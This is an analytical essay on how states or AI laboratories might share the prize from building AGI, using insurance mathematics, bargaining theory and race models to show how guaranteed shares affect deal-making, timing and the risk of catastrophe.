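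Fat tails can also make pooling fail. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009), in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, model insurers that together have enough capacity to cover catastrophes but may refuse to cover them or to share the risk with one another. This can happen when losses have fat tails and limited liability keeps insurers from losing more than their capital. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves a related result for certain independent losses with infinite expected value. A member who takes an average of several such losses is more likely to exceed any given level of loss than a member who keeps a single one.

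To see why, suppose that each of two members has a 1% chance of losing more than a million dollars, and that the chance again falls tenfold for each hundredfold increase in the loss. If they split their losses equally, each loses more than a million whenever the combined loss exceeds two million. Each member has about a 0.7% chance of suffering a loss that large alone, and a loss that large to either member would now cost both more than a million. The chance therefore rises from 1% to about 1.4%. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concludes that members would keep such losses to themselves but would share losses with finite averages.

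The AGI prize is a gain, and the same mathematics that makes it harmful to spread losses makes it beneficial to spread gains. Chen and colleagues show that everyone who prefers more to less would choose to spread independent gains of this kind, whatever their attitude to risk.

The pool also divides a single prize instead of combining several independent ones. Miao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*, study a similar case, in which one random factor affects everybody and each member also has a separate factor. In the AGI race, the common factor is the size of the prize, and the separate factors determine who wins it. They find that if the common factor has a fat enough tail, spreading the risk makes large outcomes more likely, even if the separate factors depend on one another.

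In the example above, a guaranteed 20% share has about a 4.5% chance of bringing in more than a million units, because the prize would have to exceed 5 million. A 20% chance of the whole prize has only a 2% chance of doing so. The share is more likely to exceed any other amount above 1 unit too, so even a risk-seeking state would prefer it. An upper limit on the prize weakens this conclusion. If the prize cannot exceed a trillion units, a state can get more than 200 billion only by winning outright, and a sufficiently risk-seeking government might still race.

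The problem with pooled losses would return if the members also promised to pay for one another's AI accidents. A few such accidents could be extremely costly, and each member would have to help pay for everyone's. An agreement limited to shares of the prize avoids this.

### No winner, or ruin for everyone

The race might end without a winner, for example because several states reach AGI at about the same time. Suppose that each state then keeps its present 10 units, with or without a deal. Let q be the chance that some member wins, and p a state's own chance of winning if anyone does. The state's gain in expected utility from signing is

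q × [u(s × V) − p × u(V) − (1 − p) × u(w)]

The possibility that no one wins adds the same amount to the value of taking a guaranteed share as to the value of racing, so it cancels out. A state that would prefer a share to racing if a winner were certain should therefore also prefer it if a winner is unlikely.

The gain from pooling shrinks as q, the chance of a winner, falls, which matters if the deal has drawbacks. For two powers with logarithmic utility and even odds, an even split raises expected utility by about 1.7 if a winner is certain and by 0.17 if the chance of a winner is 10%. In the 10% case, each power should be willing to give up as much as about 35% of the resources it would have if nobody won, in order to secure the deal.

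If a catastrophe is equally likely with and without the deal, and leaves each state equally badly off in both cases, it makes the gain from signing smaller but never turns it into a loss. A catastrophe with probability c multiplies the gain by 1 − c. The pool cannot compensate anyone for the catastrophe, because the member that would have to pay would have lost everything too.

The risk of catastrophe still affects whether the states should want anyone to build AGI. Suppose a catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening and would leave each of the two powers with 0.01 units. The race would then be worth about 6 units to each power instead of 100, less than the 10 units each has now. An even split would be worth about 98 units instead of 5,000. Both powers would still prefer sharing to racing, but they would rather keep what they have than race. The comparison changes if the deal itself changes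 the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how guaranteed shares affect the incentive to race.

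## How the shares are set and when to sign

In Forethought's main example the two powers have even odds, so an equal split is the obvious bargain. If one had an 80% chance of winning, it would want more than half, and the two would have to negotiate how much more. They would also have to decide whether to sign immediately or wait until they knew more about who was ahead.

### Which splits both states would accept

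Suppose one state, the leader, has a probability p of winning, and its rival has the remaining 1 − p. With logarithmic utility, a prize of 10,000 units and a fallback of 1, the expected utility of racing is 4p for the leader and 4(1 − p) for the rival. The smallest amounts they would accept instead are their certainty equivalents:

leader's minimum = 10^(4p)

rival's minimum = 10^(4(1 − p))

A leader with an 80% chance of winning needs at least 1,585 units to accept a deal, while its rival needs only 6.3. Both would therefore accept any split that gives the leader between about 16% and 99.9% of the prize. Political scientists call these splits the bargaining range.

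Forethought calculates that an even split stays inside this range until the leader's chance reaches about 92.5%, because beyond that point the leader's expected utility from racing, 4p, exceeds the utility of 5,000 units, about 3.7. At 99%, the leader demands at least 91% of the prize, and the surplus falls to 8.8% of the total. Forethought concludes that some deal is possible at any odds short of certainty, though strictly the range closes once the leader's chance passes about 99.999%, because the pool leaves out the 1 unit that the loser would have kept.

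A less risk-averse leader would refuse an even split at a much lower chance of winning. With square-root utility, it would refuse once its chance exceeded about 70%, while with a risk-aversion index of 2 it would refuse only above about 99.99%.

### Choosing one split

A range that runs from 16% to 99.9% settles very little. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing a single point in it. The parties should pick the agreement that maximises the product of their gains in utility, with each gain measured from what that party could expect without an agreement. If a leader with an 80% chance receives x units, the product is

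(log x − 3.2) × (log(10,000 − x) − 0.8)

This is largest when x is about 7,850, which gives the leader 78.5% of the prize, close to its 80% chance of winning. Another rule would give each side its minimum and split the surplus equally. The leader would then get 1,585 units plus half of 8,409, or about 58% of the prize.

| Leader's chance | Leader's minimum | Rival's minimum | Surplus | Leader's share by Nash's rule | Leader's share if they halve the surplus |
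|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | 78.5% | 58% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 88.5% | 70% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 94% | 82% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 98.5% | 96% |

Governments don't have to follow either rule. But if both governments have logarithmic utility, a treaty that set each state's share equal to its chance of winning would come close to Nash's solution.

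Nash's rule can produce very unequal shares when states differ in their attitudes to risk. If a state with logarithmic utility bargains at even odds with one that has square-root utility, the rule gives the more cautious state about 22% and the bolder one 78%, because the cautious state would suffer more if the talks failed. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) describes this disadvantage as the usual prediction when the parties bargain over sure outcomes, but shows that it need not hold if an agreement might leave a party worse off than no agreement. This could happen to a state that slowed its AI programme in return for a share and then received nothing. A very cautious state might have to be offered more before it would take that risk.

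### Bargains that states miss

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used a bargaining range to ask why wars happen. In his model, states A and B dispute something they could divide. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p, and the states lose c_A and c_B respectively by fighting. Two risk-neutral states would both rather accept any division that gives A a fraction between p − c_A and p + c_B than fight.

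In Fearon's example, two states can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state, so both gain from any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon adds that risk aversion widens this range of splits, and that two risk-averse states would both prefer some splits to fighting even if war cost nothing.

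The AGI race in Forethought's example is like that costless war. The figures include no cost of racing, so the whole surplus comes from risk aversion. A costly race would give even risk-neutral states a reason to make a deal. If racing destroyed a fifth of the prize, a deal between two risk-neutral states with even odds would create a surplus of 1,999 units.

Fearon asks why rational leaders fail to find these bargains. One possible reason is that the stakes cannot be divided, but he doubts that this is common, because states can usually add money or concessions on another issue. He gives more weight to the danger that a state will break the agreement when it gets the chance. He compares such states to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight, but would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Repeated dealings don't help the gunslingers, because a victim cannot retaliate.

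His other main explanation is that leaders have private knowledge of their own strength and resolve, and reasons to mislead their opponents about it. This can prevent a deal even if both sides would keep it.

### When both sides expect to win

Two states that disagree about the odds may together demand more than the whole prize. Suppose the prize is 10,000 units and the leader is 95% sure of winning, while its rival thinks the odds are even. The leader demands 6,310 units and the rival 100, which leaves 3,590 to bargain over. The rival would demand only 1.6 units if it accepted the leader's odds, but the difference is small relative to the prize. If the rival is also 95% sure of winning, the two states demand about 12,600 units in total, and no fixed split can satisfy both.

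Risk-averse states can agree on fixed shares even when both are quite optimistic about winning. Two equally confident states with logarithmic utility can agree as long as each puts its own chance below about 92.5%. With square-root utility the limit is about 70%, and two risk-neutral states can't agree if each thinks it is more likely than not to win.

States that are too confident for fixed shares could still agree to a smaller payment to the loser. Suppose each of two states is 95% sure of winning, and they agree that the winner will keep 90% of the prize and give the loser 10%. By its own estimate, each state then has an expected utility of

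0.95 × log 9,000 + 0.05 × log 1,000 = 3.91

Racing has an expected utility of only 3.8, so both would sign. Each expects to win and give up part of the prize, but it is protected if it loses. Bolder states, with square-root utility and the same confidence, could only agree to guarantee the loser less than 1%. A large bonus for winning also leaves much more at stake in the race than equal shares would.

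Two governments could both be 95% sure of winning, even if both have capable analysts. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argues that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so rational states can disagree only because of private information. He allows that in practice leaders may also misjudge a complicated situation or believe their own propaganda.

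If the two sides disagree because of private information, they could in principle share what they know and find a bargain. The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows why they may not. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its own troops, and Japan could not explain its plan for winning without spoiling it.

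States in an AGI race would have similar trouble. A government could prove its lead by showing rivals its most capable systems, but they might learn how to copy the work or what to sabotage. The government would also have a strong motive to exaggerate its lead. Under Nash's rule, a leader that convinced its rival it had a 95% chance of winning instead of 80% would gain about 1,500 units.

Fearon argues that talk alone changes little in such cases, because a weak state would say the same things as a strong one. In July 1914 German leaders discounted Russian warnings as bluster, since Russia had reason to threaten war whether or not it meant to fight. A signal is more convincing if a weaker state would lose too much by imitating it. In the AGI race, the obvious signal of this kind is to build more computing capacity and train larger systems, so a state might race harder to bargain from a stronger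 position.

Some disagreements make a bargain easier to reach. In a reply to the announcement *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), a reader called OscarD proposes that the United States and China build one superintelligence together and teach it from both Western and Chinese texts. If each government sincerely believes that careful moral reflection would vindicate its own values, each will expect to like the result. Their conflicting beliefs then make the joint project more attractive to both, although one of them would presumably be disappointed with the outcome.

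### The argument for signing early

Forethought argues that both sides should want to sign as soon as they can. The argument starts by assuming that both are rational and have the same information. Their current estimate of p is then also their best guess of what the estimate will be later, because if they expected it to rise, they would already have raised it.

Second, the surplus falls more when the odds become more lopsided than it rises when they become more even by the same amount. News that could move the odds either way therefore lowers the surplus on average.

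Suppose the odds are even today and news will soon move them to 80/20 in favour of one side or the other. Either way, the surplus will fall from 9,800 units to about 8,409. The argument also holds if one side is already ahead. When the leader's chance is 80%, the surplus is about 8,409. If that chance is equally likely to move to 70% or 90%, the surplus will become 9,353 or 6,016, an average of about 7,685.

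After the news arrives, the pool still has 10,000 units to divide, and the surplus is smaller only because the state that is now ahead can demand more. By waiting, each state loses the certainty of its terms. If the two start from even odds and would halve the surplus after the news, one would receive 5,789 units and the other 4,211. To a state with logarithmic utility, an even chance of either amount is worth about 4,937 units, only 63 fewer than the 5,000 it would get from an even split today. If they would instead follow Nash's rule after the news, the amounts would be about 7,850 and 2,150, and waiting would be worth about 4,110.

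The loss from a short delay thus depends on how closely the shares would follow the odds. Either way, it is small compared with the loss from never signing, which leaves each state with a race worth 100 units. The greatest danger of waiting is that one state will win before the talks finish. Owners of a common oil field face a milder version of this choice when they decide whether to fix their shares before they drill and learn who has the richest part.

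Forethought expects the weaker side to be more eager to sign early and the leader to have some reason to wait. Suppose again that the leader's chance is 80% and will move to 70% or 90%, and that the two sides always split the surplus equally. Signing now would give the leader 5,789 units and the rival 4,211. Waiting would be worth about 6,090 units to the leader and about 3,760 to the rival.

The rival can solve this problem by offering better terms. If it offers the leader 6,150 units today and keeps 3,850, both do better than they would by waiting. Under Nash's rule, the leader in this example would slightly prefer to sign at once even without better terms.

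### Why states may wait anyway

Forethought's timing argument assumes that both sides agree on the odds. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), the economist Muhamet Yildiz shows how bargaining can stall when the two sides disagree. In his model, two parties bargain over a fixed amount, and one of them makes an offer in each round. A party's bargaining power depends on how often it expects to make the offers. Both are optimistic about this and revise their beliefs as the rounds go by. Each waits because it thinks events will soon prove it right and persuade the other to accept its terms.

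Suppose one party thinks it has a 50% chance of making each offer, and the other thinks its own chance is 75%. Both would revise these beliefs as readily as if they were based on only four earlier rounds, and each round of delay reduces the total by 1%. In Yildiz's model, these parties settle after five rounds without agreement, having lost about 5% of the total. They are still optimistic then, but they are learning so slowly that neither expects to change the other's mind soon enough to make waiting worthwhile. However, Yildiz showed in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* that parties who will remain optimistic for long enough agree immediately.

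The AGI race has the features that cause delay in this model, because new AI systems keep providing evidence about who is ahead. Each government might expect next year's results to convince its rival that the rival is losing. The parties in Yildiz's model can always settle in a later round, but the AGI race may end while a state is still waiting for the evidence to persuade its rival.

The timing argument also assumes that the two sides' preferences stay the same. If governments' utility is square-root now but becomes logarithmic as they grasp what losing would mean, the surplus at even odds will grow from 4,900 units to 9,800. Governments may also not yet believe that anyone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. A share is worth less when a winner is less likely, so a sceptical government might refuse a deal today that it would welcome in two years.

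An early deal is valuable only if the parties can enforce it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse. Better monitoring can change this, as it did when satellites let states check compliance with arms treaties. If the tools for verifying an AI agreement are still a few years away, talks today might produce only a statement of intent.

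Enforcement creates a problem of its own. Fearon models states that must first agree on one of two deals and then keep to it. The longer they expect a deal to last, the easier it is to enforce, because each has more future cooperation to lose by cheating. But the better deal is then worth more to whoever gets it, so both hold out longer. If two states receive fractions x and y of the benefits under their preferred and less preferred deals, and r is the yearly rate at which they discount the future, the average delay in the cases where they do not agree at once is

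(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement. Suppose the choice is between 60:40 and 40:60, and each state's cost is 0.1. At a discount rate of 5% the average delay is four years, and at 1% it is twenty.

Shares of the AGI prize might last for centuries, so states would have a strong incentive to hold out, and each additional party could hold out too. But the formula probably exaggerates the delay. Fearon allows only two deals, while real negotiators could agree on a split between 60:40 and 40:60. His states can also wait indefinitely, losing a steady amount as they do, whereas two powers that thought AGI was three years away would know they could lose everything by holding out.

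### Signing before anyone understands the terms

Even if two governments could sign an enforceable deal today, they might not understand what they were giving up, because nobody knows what the largest resources after AGI will be or what people will want to do with them. Forethought compares the problem to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

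A state's values may change too. Forethought notes that governments might be unsure how their own decision-making will change, especially if officials rely on AI advice they don't fully understand or trust. A later government could reject its predecessor's reasons for accepting a share and still be bound by it.

Some regret is part of insurance. A state that wins the race and has to hand over 5,000 units will wish it had never signed, just as someone whose house never burns down might want the premiums back. Forethought is more worried about deals that were mistakes given what the parties could have known when they signed.

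One remedy is to give the deal an expiry date. The parties could first divide only the resources they expect to be useful within 20 years, then negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. Forethought suggests that this provision for review may have made the treaty possible. But a state that had pulled ahead by the review date would demand better terms, and both parties might race for a stronger position as the date approached. If one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage before then, it would have no reason to renew the deal.

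The parties could also agree to cancel a deal that turns out to have been badly conceived. Courts release people from contracts they signed under duress or because of certain mistakes, although poor judgement alone is seldom enough. Forethought suggests that the parties could choose a future AI model to decide whether their reasoning had been sound. But in a pool of two equal members, the winner would keep an extra 5,000 units if the deal were cancelled, so it would have a strong incentive to present ordinary regret as a mistake in its original reasoning. It would be safer to hold the review before anyone had won, or to give the decision to a judge the winner could not influence.

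Replying to the announcement by Forethought and finm, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests taking this idea further. If the parties trust a future judge to cancel a bad deal, they could agree now only on general principles of exchange and let wiser actors work out the terms. This would reduce the risk of signing away something valuable by mistake. But a promise of fair treatment is harder to value than a promise of 20%, and easier for a winner to reinterpret, so a risk-averse state would lose some of what it wants from a pool.

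A cap on how much the parties can commit would keep the shares definite. Forethought proposes one for individuals, who might be able to stake no more than 10% of their eventual claims. Suppose two states with even odds of winning pooled only a tenth of the prize and split it equally. The winner would end up with 9,500 units and the loser with about 500. With logarithmic utility, this deal would be worth about 2,180 units to each state before the race, compared with 100 for racing without a deal and 5,000 for splitting everything evenly. The capped deal would provide nearly 80% of the gain in expected utility from full sharing, or a little under half with square-root utility. A winner that came to regret the deal would have given up 5% of the prize instead of half.

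## What guaranteed shares do to the incentive to race

Sharing the prize can also change how states behave before anyone wins it. A state that will receive half of the prize whether or not it wins has less reason to cut corners on safety to finish first. If a slower race is safer, pooling has a benefit besides insurance, and even risk-neutral states may gain from it.

Suppose two risk-neutral states have even odds, and a catastrophe would leave each with almost nothing. A race with a 30% risk of catastrophe is worth about 3,500 units to each state. If guaranteed shares slow the race enough to cut that risk to 10%, an even split is worth 4,500 units. Each state gains about 1,000 units even though it is indifferent to risk. For states with logarithmic utility, the extra safety adds to the gain from insurance. If a catastrophe would leave each state with 0.01 units, an even split is worth about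 98 units at a 30% risk and about 1,350 at a 10% risk.

How much the shares would slow the race depends on why states race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal answer, using a model in which several teams compete to build the first AI and each can skimp on safety to finish sooner. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The model also has the surprising result that the danger grows when teams know more about one another. A guaranteed share reduces what a state loses if a rival wins, even though it can't make the rivals like each other.

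### Why shared ruin may not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a catastrophe is not enough to make states careful, because waiting does not protect a state from its rival's mistakes.

Tan's model has two risk-neutral states that could each deploy an AGI worth V. The state that deploys first is the leader, and it pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the leader receives a fraction 1 − S of its value while the follower receives S. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. The expected payoffs are

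leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison. The state therefore deploys when

V > I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

This threshold does not depend on D, so a worse catastrophe does not delay deployment. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back can expect to survive. There, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

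If the two states decided together, they would count the loss from a catastrophe twice, once for each of them, and deploy only when

V > [I + 2(1 − π)D] ÷ π

Suppose the AGI is 90% likely to be safe, each of two states would lose 10 in a catastrophe, and deployment costs 1. If the winner takes everything, a state will deploy once the AGI is worth more than about 1.1, but the two states gain overall only if it is worth more than about 3.3. When the AGI is worth 2, the leader expects to lose 0.2 and the follower 1. Each state would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

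Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a similar result for competing firms, according to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). The firms may keep racing even when AGI has a negative expected value, because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part.

Giving the follower a larger share raises the value at which states deploy. Tan sets the two thresholds equal to find the share at which a state would wait as long as the two states together would want:

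S* = (1 − π)D ÷ [I + 2(1 − π)D]

With the numbers above, the critical share S* is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one third. If the AGI is worth 2 and the follower gets a third of it, the leader expects to lose 0.8 and the follower 0.4, so neither wants to go first. The critical share rises to about 48% if the catastrophe is ten times as bad and falls to about 8% if it is a tenth as bad, but it never exceeds one half.

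Tan also considers making the leader post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed an AGI without independent safety certification. If the winner takes everything, the collateral would have to be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe to match the joint threshold. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against global ruin. Sharing the prize requires no such sum in advance, because the winner pays from its gains.

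### Who pays to build the AGI

In Tan's example, a follower receives a third of the prize but would receive two thirds if it won. With a guaranteed share, a state receives the same amount whether it wins or loses, so S is 0.5 for two equal states. The deployment threshold is then infinite. Each state would receive half of the value, but only the leader would bear I, so each would wait for the other to build the AGI, however valuable it was.

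Tan sees an advantage in setting the follower's share somewhat above S*, because nobody knows the true risk and a delay would do less harm than ruin. But if the members never build a safe and valuable AGI, they will have no prize to share.

They can avoid this deadlock by sharing the cost as well. If each of two equal members pays half of I no matter who builds the AGI, each receives half of the joint payoff. Both then want to deploy when the AGI is worth more than 3.3, which is also when deployment benefits them as a pair.

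Cost sharing has a very different effect if winning still brings a bonus. Suppose the follower receives a fraction S of the prize and pays the same fraction of the cost. The leader's advantage is then

(1 − 2S)(πV − I)

For any S below one half, this is positive once V exceeds I ÷ π, or about 1.1 in the example, so the states would deploy as early as they would without sharing. A one-third share delayed deployment only because the leader had to pay the whole cost.

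Unequal guaranteed shares also remove the advantage of going first, but the members may disagree about when to deploy. If one state has 70% of the prize and pays 70% of the cost, it gains from deployment once the AGI is worth about 2.7. The state with 30% gains only once the AGI is worth about 4.8, because it would lose as much in a catastrophe but receive less from success. The pool therefore needs a rule for deciding when the AGI is safe enough to deploy.

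Even equal shares leave one motive to race in place. A government may believe that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, which gives it an additional reason to lead that Tan calls the "saviour premium":

D × (π_self − π_rival)

If a state thinks its own AGI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, the premium in the example is 1, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. The state would then rather lead at any positive value of V, even if the two split the prize evenly. It might stop racing if it could inspect and improve its rival's safety work, but a larger share would not ease its worry about that work.

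Inspections can make a race more dangerous if the winner still takes everything. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early stages, when each state can see that the other is far from finishing. But a state that sees its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing.

### Three laboratories without a contest

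Tan's thresholds show when a state would deploy, but not how much slower or safer development would become. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for these effects among three competing AI laboratories.

Each of the three laboratories chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The model covers a takeoff period that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster research shortens this period but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain. Otherwise, each keeps a fixed amount, and one also wins a commercial prize. Reaching the end of the takeoff a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize over that rival by about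 2.5.

Gan then supposes that speed no longer affects who wins the prize, so each laboratory has a one-third chance. To a risk-neutral laboratory, that chance is worth the same as a guaranteed third of the prize, so the results also describe a pool with equal shares.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the whole prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
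| Half the prize shared equally, half contested | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Whole prize shared equally | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One speed limit, chosen to maximise joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The effect is large because a laboratory in a race resists delay mainly to protect its chance of winning. Gan adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe and calculates how far the total must fall before a laboratory accepts one more month of delay. For a racing laboratory, the required fall is about 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 0.25 points compensate the laboratory for waiting a month longer for its rewards, and 0.5 points arise because it ignores the losses that its speed may cause the other two laboratories. The remaining 7.5 points compensate it for a lower chance of winning the prize, and are no longer needed when shares are equal.

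These results come from a scenario rather than measurements of real laboratories. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories use half their computing power for research. He then adjusted the strength of the contest until the laboratories chose that share. Discounting and ignored losses could not explain such a fast race, so the contest had to explain almost all of it.

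The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest also depends on what he removes first. Removing the contest alone achieves 91% of the reduction in catastrophe probability that the joint speed limit would achieve. If each laboratory already counted all the damage its own research might cause, research would fall to 3.1% and the probability of catastrophe to 33%, and removing the contest would then account for only 39% of the total reduction. The two orders average 65%. The 91% figure applies to a pool that only shares the prize, because its members would still ignore one another's losses.

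Sharing also slows the race less when racing is less dangerous. If a full-speed race has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 75%, removing the contest achieves 69% of the reduction that a joint speed limit would achieve. At 15%, it achieves 35%. Below about 12%, the laboratories would use at least half of their computing power for research even without a contest, to get their rewards sooner. A government that thought AGI was nearly safe might therefore welcome a guaranteed share as insurance and continue at the same speed.

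States could have a stronger incentive to race than laboratories do, which would leave more for a pool to remove. In Gan's main example, the contested prize is half of everything the laboratories could gain, and each laboratory keeps a fixed amount even if it loses. If three quarters were contested, the laboratories would use 95% of their computing power for research, the most the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe would be 81%. A state that loses to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage may keep almost nothing, so nearly the whole value of AGI would be contested.

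### When holding back is stable

RAND researchers found a similar role for the gap between winning and losing in a model of two countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one country will certainly build AGI first. The first country receives A and the other receives B. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and if either accelerates, both bear a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than one half. If both start at the baseline pace, neither gains by accelerating as long as

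(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is what a country would gain by accelerating alone. On the illustrative scale, if x is 30%, that gain is about 2,000 units when the winner takes everything. It drops to 1,000 if the winner gives the loser 2,500 units, and to zero if they split the prize evenly. With an even split, any shared loss makes mutual restraint stable.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a larger potential catastrophe discourages racing, which seems to contradict Tan. The results differ because two countries in their model can avoid the danger if both hold back, while in Tan's model the race is already under way and the rival will deploy anyway. Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to race in both models, so states can set up a pool without knowing which is right.

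Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose each round whether to accelerate, until someone builds AGI. These countries earn something from ordinary AI progress, and a country might accelerate for that income alone. With an even split of the final prize, mutual restraint is still stable if the extra income in a round is small enough compared with c. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the limit is one ninth of c. A pool that covers only AGI could therefore fail to slow states that want better weapons or faster economic growth next year.

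Sharing the prize can weaken the incentive to race even if the shares are unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) compares racing towards superintelligence with a pause that puts safety first. In its model, a state that pauses may still win, but racing would improve its odds. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and everyone loses C if the winner loses control.

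For two equally capable states with fairly low technological uncertainty, their formula gives these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage W | Cost C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the loser gets nothing, a state will pause alongside its rival only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A pool could guarantee the loser about 23% of the prize, or 30% as much as the winner gets, which would reduce W to 0.7. The states would still need to trust each other, because mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable when the harm from losing control falls between the two thresholds for a given W.

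Trust matters less if rivals can watch each other and respond quickly. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. The risk of disaster grows as the leading firm's capabilities move further ahead of safety. The firms race if the risk is low and restrain themselves without any agreement if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

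Fudenberg and Koh do not model shared prizes, but their results suggest that shares would probably matter most in the low and intermediate cases. States that already fear disaster enough to slow down would need the pool mainly as insurance.

### Free riding inside the pool

A pool that weakens the incentive to race may also weaken the incentive to do useful work. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that a team faces this problem when its members divide everything they produce and cannot observe one another's effort. Each member does all of their own extra work but receives only part of what that work produces, so no way of dividing the output makes everyone work as hard as would be best for the team.

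Suppose five states each have a guaranteed 20% share of the prize, and one of them could spend 100 units on research that would increase the prize by 300. The pool would gain 200 units overall, but the state that funded the research would get back only 60, so it would lose 40. In a race, the same state would spend 100 units to improve its odds of winning by two percentage points, because that is worth about 200 units to it, even if the research added nothing to the prize.

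Pooling has a smaller effect on the incentive to pay for safety. If the prize is 10,000 units, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth about 100 units to the five states combined. A risk-neutral state gains about 20 of those units whether it has a 20% share of the prize or a 20% chance of winning it. States would therefore free ride on one another's safety research even without a pool. If states have logarithmic utility and 0.01 units remain after a catastrophe, the same cut in risk raises a pool member's expected utility by almost twice as much as a racing state's, because the member has more to lose.

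The members could require one another to spend more computing power on safety. In Gan's model, laboratories normally spend 5% of their computing power on it. If all of them had to spend 25%, the probability of catastrophe without a race would fall from about 12% to 8%. In a race it would fall only from 75% to 54%, because laboratories would offset part of the extra safety by increasing their research from 50% to 75%. Gan makes this point about the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

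Members might also try to discourage free riding by giving larger shares to those who contribute more. This would revive the race if they measured contributions by whose AI was most capable or who reached AGI first. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 48.7% when half of the prize goes to the winner, about four times as high as when the laboratories share all of it.

It would be safer to reward contributions that don't depend on being ahead. The members could fix each state's payments in advance, in proportion to its share, and give credit for safety research that inspectors have checked. Holmström's problem arises because members can't see one another's effort, so better monitoring would also make it easier to penalise a state that did too little.

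Contributions of technology need more care than contributions of money. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a regulator that pairs laboratories to share computing power, data and discoveries. This cooperation brings deployment closer, so the regulator would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research. If the fee were too low, the scheme would speed up the race.

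Sharing discoveries can also slow a race if nobody can get ahead by keeping them secret. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its findings at once, all three would slow to the pace of the joint speed limit, because each would move the same frontier and bear all the danger that its research added to its own stake. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft model of technology races between states, suggests that a leader could offer part of its technology in return for restraint. Such a deal can sometimes hold when the leader could not pay the laggard to stop, but in some cases only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

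### How risk aversion changes the race

Guaranteeing the loser even a small share can remove much of a risk-averse state's incentive to win. The table shows how much of the original utility gap between winning and losing remains when the loser receives part of a 10,000-unit prize and the winner keeps the rest.

| Loser's share | Risk-neutral | √r | log r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (falls back to 1 unit) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
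| 1% | 98% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 64% | 24% |
| 25% | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

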